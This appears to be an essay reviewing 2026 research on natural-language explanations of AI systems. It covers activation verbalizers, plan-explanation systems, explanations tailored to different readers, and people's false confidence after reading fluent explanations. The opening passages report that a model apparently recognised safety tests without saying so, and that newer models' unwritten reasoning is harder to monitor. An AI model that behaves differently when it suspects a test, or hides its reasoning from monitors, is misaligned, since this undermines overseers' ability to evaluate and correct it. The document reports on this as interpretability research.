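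The explanations repeatedly suggested that Claude had recognised a safety test. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while programming, such as deleting important files, 16 per cent of the explanations showed signs of this recognition, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26 per cent on a standard programming benchmark and less than 1 per cent in real conversations. This last figure suggests that the translator was not adding the suspicion regardless of context.

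But the verbalizer is itself a copy of Claude. If an activation describes an artificial-looking scene, the verbalizer might infer that the scene is a test and attribute that idea to the original model. This would resemble the human simulator, since the text would describe what an intelligent reader of the scene would think. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies in other ways, including by changing the prompt, which is a sensible precaution against this error.

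If the verbalizer's text were reliable, it would faithfully describe the model's internal process in ordinary words, which the self-explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested by prediction are not guaranteed to do. Producing the text would still take a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of words or word pieces for each activation. Anthropic considers it impractical to translate every step of a long conversation.

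Demand for such tools is growing anyway. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people can learn less from what newer models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

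## One explanation written for several kinds of reader

The output of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizer is hard to check because nobody has a correct translation to compare it with. Splitting the work into two stages avoids this problem. A formal method, such as a planning program, first computes what is true, and a language model then puts the result into words. Researchers can check the words against the computed result, and the model can word the same result differently for an engineer and an accountant.

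Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use this two-stage design to answer questions about plans. They justify it partly on the grounds that language models are unreliable planners, a reason that has weakened as models have improved. However well the model plans, a computed answer is still useful for checking the wording.

### From a question to a plan and back

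In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, and there is time for only one. The planning software describes the problem with two kinds of set. A **minimal conflict** is a set of goals that the parent can't achieve together, although dropping any one of them would make the rest possible. The only one here is {dinner, match}. (The paper prints it as two sets, {dinner} and {match}, which would mean that each was impossible on its own.) A **minimal correction** is a set of goals to give up so that all the others fit, with none given up unnecessarily. The two here are {dinner} and {match}.

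Suppose the current plan includes the match, and the parent types "How can I find time to cook dinner?" The system answers in three steps:

1. A language model sorts the question into one of six types and matches its topic to a known goal. The result is a formal query of the type "how can this be achieved?", applied to {dinner}.
2. The planning software takes the two corrections and discards {dinner}, since giving up dinner would defeat the purpose. It also removes any goal that the current plan already misses. This leaves {match}.
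3. A language model turns {match} into "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

The parent already has a word for everything in the formal answer, so the sentence loses nothing.

### Where the words can go wrong

Each time a language model handles the question or the answer, it can introduce an error. The table gives a made-up example of an error for each kind of step.

| Step | Possible mistake | Possible check |
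|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | "How can I cook dinner?" becomes "Can I cook dinner?" | Show the user how the system read the question |
| Selecting facts | The answer presents one of two ways to free the evening as the only way | Compare it with the full list of corrections |
| Summarising | A conflict among three activities becomes a conflict between two | Translate the summary back into sets and compare |
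| Rewording | "Cancel the match" becomes "move the match", which this task does not allow | Translate back and compare |

The first mistake matters because, in the framework, "Can I cook dinner?" means "Can I cook dinner without giving up anything in the plan?" The sample answer for that type of question is "It is not possible." A parent could easily conclude that cooking dinner is impossible, even though cancelling the match would make time for it.

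Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly. That figure may overstate its accuracy on questions that users typed themselves. About three in five of the questions in the study were suggestions that users had clicked on, which a language model had written to fit the question types the system supported. If the sample had the same mix and all nine errors were in typed questions, the system misinterpreted nearly a quarter of those.

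The system shows users how it has interpreted a question before it answers, so that they can catch such errors. It can do the same for a new goal. If a user asks it to "deliver p2 before p0", it can reply that it will not deliver p0 to its destination until p2 has reached its own.

Understanding a question's words correctly may not reveal what the person needs. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that two people can ask the same question about the same prediction for different reasons. One may want to change the outcome, while the other wants to learn about the subject the model deals with. They propose that a language model choose a suitable explanation method for each question, perhaps after asking about the user's goal, but they have not tested this.

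Explaining larger problems requires selecting and summarizing. The main task in Fouilhé and colleagues' study had 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. In one example from the model's instructions, Alice's basketball, Alice's time with friends and the parent's laundry can't all fit together, but any two of them can. A summary that says Alice can't both play basketball and see friends would therefore be false. The researchers did not measure how often the summaries were correct.

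### Translating the answer back

Other researchers have built such checks for explanations of predictions. The formal result they check against is usually a table from SHAP, a method that gives each input a positive or negative share of a model's prediction. In *How good is my story?* (2024), one language model writes an explanation of the table, and a second extracts the facts from the finished text. A program then compares the extracted signs and order of importance with the table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) turns this into a loop in which the writing model receives a list of its errors and revises the text.

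*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) warns that language models may reverse the sign of a counterintuitive effect, so signs need particular attention. In Chen and colleagues' study, a participant objected to extra bedrooms lowering the price of a house. A language model might write instead that the bedrooms raised the price, which would leave the reader's mistaken belief in place when the explanation could have corrected it.

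These checks cover only what is in the table. If the text adds that extra bedrooms put off buyers without children, nothing in the table can confirm or refute it.

A full round trip translates the text back into formal language and compares the two formal versions. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses this method to check translations from ordinary language into logic, and treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient for a correct translation. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a comparison on mathematical statements in which the round trip had an F-score of 0.65, against 0.85 for the competing method.

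Agreement is not enough, partly because the round trip tests only whether the information is still in the text, and a particular reader may be unable to understand it. In the dinner example, "Give up goal M" translates back perfectly into {match}, but it means nothing to a parent who has never seen the label. A model that has the list of goals could even recover {match} from "the evening thing".

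Requiring exact agreement would also rule out useful simplifications. An explanation for a beginner should leave things out, but it should not add anything false. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) compares two versions clause by clause in both directions, which distinguishes omissions from additions. A system that writes for several readers could allow different omissions for each reader while forbidding unsupported additions in every version.

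### Whether conversation helps

Fouilhé and colleagues tested their system with 131 people, who had 15 minutes to choose the most valuable set of family activities that would fit into a day. About half could ask a language model questions in their own words. The rest chose from fixed questions and got answers from templates. The language model group found the explanations significantly more helpful, but their plans scored an average of 20.8 out of a possible 27, compared with 20.5 for the template group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

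The researchers describe fitting the vocabulary to the user as crucial, but their experiment did not compare wordings for different readers.

### The same plan for three kinds of reader

In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) vary the wording for different readers. Their system, COMPASS, explains plans for teams of robots and people in two settings, a building site and a farm. It writes each explanation for one of three kinds of reader: an AI expert, a domain expert from finance or administration, or a non-expert. The prompt also sets one of two levels of detail, one of two tones and one of three formats, giving 36 versions of an explanation for each setting.

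COMPASS chooses among these options according to what similar readers have accepted. It estimates the acceptance rate of an option, such as writing in paragraphs, as

r = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2),

and gives the option a value of

5 + 15κr^0.88.

Here κ is 1 if the option suits the reader's estimated attention and understanding, 0.75 if it partly suits them, and 0.5 if it does not. In a demonstration scenario, AI experts' acceptances of paragraphs rise from 29 to 34 and their rejections from 8 to 57, so the estimated acceptance rate drops from 0.77 to 0.38. With κ at 1, the value of paragraphs drops from 16.9 to 11.3, and COMPASS switches to a numbered list.

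This procedure learns what people accept, which may differ from what they understand. If readers like short explanations that leave out the risk of failure, COMPASS will favour the options that tend to produce them.

To test whether the three versions differed, Vázquez and colleagues asked five computer scientists to identify the intended reader of each of the 72 explanations. They were right 49.8 per cent of the time for the building site and 62.4 per cent for the farm. Random guessing among the three profiles would be right 33.3 per cent of the time.

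| Intended reader | Recognised, building site (%) | Recognised, farm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert | 44.0 | 90.0 |
| Domain expert | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| Non-expert | 36.7 | 23.3 |

(These figures average less than the overall ones, possibly because the overall ones leave out "unsure" answers.)

The raters had the most trouble recognising the versions for non-experts. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that technical terms such as "Pareto optimality" made those versions look like texts for specialists. The prompt includes an instruction to explain the Pareto front (the set of plans that can't be made cheaper without becoming less likely to succeed) to every kind of reader, and a casual tone does little to help those who don't know the concept.

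Even if the raters always recognised which reader an explanation was written for, that would not show that the reader understood it. A computer scientist can tell that a text full of kitchen analogies is for beginners without knowing whether a beginner could follow it, and would recognise the style just as easily if the analogies were misleading. None of the five raters had a background in finance, and none had to answer a question about a plan using an explanation. A better test would give each kind of reader either the version written for them or one written for someone else, then ask which plan is cheapest or what happens if a robot fails.

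A separate survey asked 32 people from the three groups for ratings instead. Most said that a version matching their stated preferences had improved their understanding, but such answers may mean little. For the building site, the four domain experts scored the new version lower than the old in seven of their 12 ratings of detail, tone and format, yet almost all of them gave it a high score for helping them understand.

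### Reasons a shopper would give

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) starts from how people already reason. The researchers asked ten people, all with university degrees, to think aloud while judging online product reviews. The participants tended to trust short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. They distrusted excessive detail, contradictions and repeated urging to buy.

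The researchers built these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT, which classified each review as real or fake and gave reasons in the same terms. One reason it gave was that a reviewer had described the product as both a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son.

In the main study, 166 people compared such explanations with a common alternative, highlighting the words that most affected a classifier's decision. They rated both for six reviews on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written reasons much better). Average ratings ranged from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction, and the written reasons were rated significantly better on all six measures.

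One of the six was understandability, which averaged 1.31, but this was a rating rather than a test of understanding. Its correlation with satisfaction was about 0.99, so the questionnaire could barely distinguish people who understood an explanation from people who liked it.

The study also provides little evidence about faithfulness. The highlighted words came from a different classifier, so participants compared explanations of two systems. Naveed and colleagues say their prompt was not meant to reproduce the classifier's logic. A second prompt asked ChatGPT for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so no participant saw a convincing explanation of a wrong answer.

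Repeating people's own cues back to them is also risky. One interviewee had believed that fake reviews were long and polished, but learned during the study that they aren't always. An explanation built from the original belief would have strengthened it, much like the confirmation bias that worried Sreedharan and colleagues.

### Confidence without understanding

Fluent text makes people feel better informed. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding written explanations to charts of a model's behaviour significantly raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust. Studies that also measure performance are less encouraging. Hong and Roth found that confidence rose substantially but accuracy barely rose, with no type of question improving by more than six percentage points. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they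 understood a model after reading explanations but predicted its decisions on new cases poorly.

The pattern also appears when people use AI to learn about other subjects. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), users of a standard assistant felt they understood a lot but learned less than users of three alternative designs. Guided hints led to the most learning.

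Explanations can also help people judge AI answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. People who could not solve a problem themselves did much better when they saw an account of the model's reasoning, or reasons for and against its answer, than when they saw only the answer. Seeing both sides also made people less likely to believe a wrong answer. A system that adapts its tone to the reader could still include the reasons against its own answer.

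### Whether one has to choose

Naveed and colleagues see a dilemma in their results, which they call a double bind. An explanation that follows the model's computation can be useless to ordinary people, as the researchers found with highlighting, while one that fits the way people reason can be useful to them but may not match what the model did. The dilemma arises because an explanation has to fit both the model and the situation in which somebody has to act, so they propose testing every explanation against both.

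Their experiment didn't measure how faithful either explanation was, so it can't show that the choice is forced. *NEURON* (2026) offers some evidence that it isn't. Its language model wrote clinical explanations from SHAP results. On criteria meant to reflect human needs, the text scored 0.807 overall, compared with 0.558 for the raw SHAP output. The text still mentioned factors that accounted for 94 per cent of the total SHAP weight. This is only partial evidence of faithfulness, because a text can mention a factor and still describe its effect incorrectly.

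Whether an explanation can be both exact and familiar depends on the reader's vocabulary. For the parent, "cancel the match" is both. But somebody who can sort boxes only by size can't apply a rule about weight, and a rule about size is wrong for 16 boxes in 100, however it is worded. Either that person has to learn to sort by weight, or somebody has to change the system, as with Chen and colleagues' editable explanations.

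For fake reviews, nobody yet knows which case applies. ChatGPT may have relied on the contradiction about the presents, as the explanation for the shopper says it did. Naveed and colleagues could test this by removing the contradiction from the review and asking ChatGPT to classify it again. If removing the stated reasons never changed the answer, the explanations would be poor guides to the classifier, however sensible they sounded.

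Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, to describe its capabilities and limitations. This information must be correct and comprehensible to deployers, the people and organisations that use the system professionally. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. Article 13 does not prescribe a test of comprehension, but a company could test this by giving deployers the instructions and asking them to predict where the system will fail.
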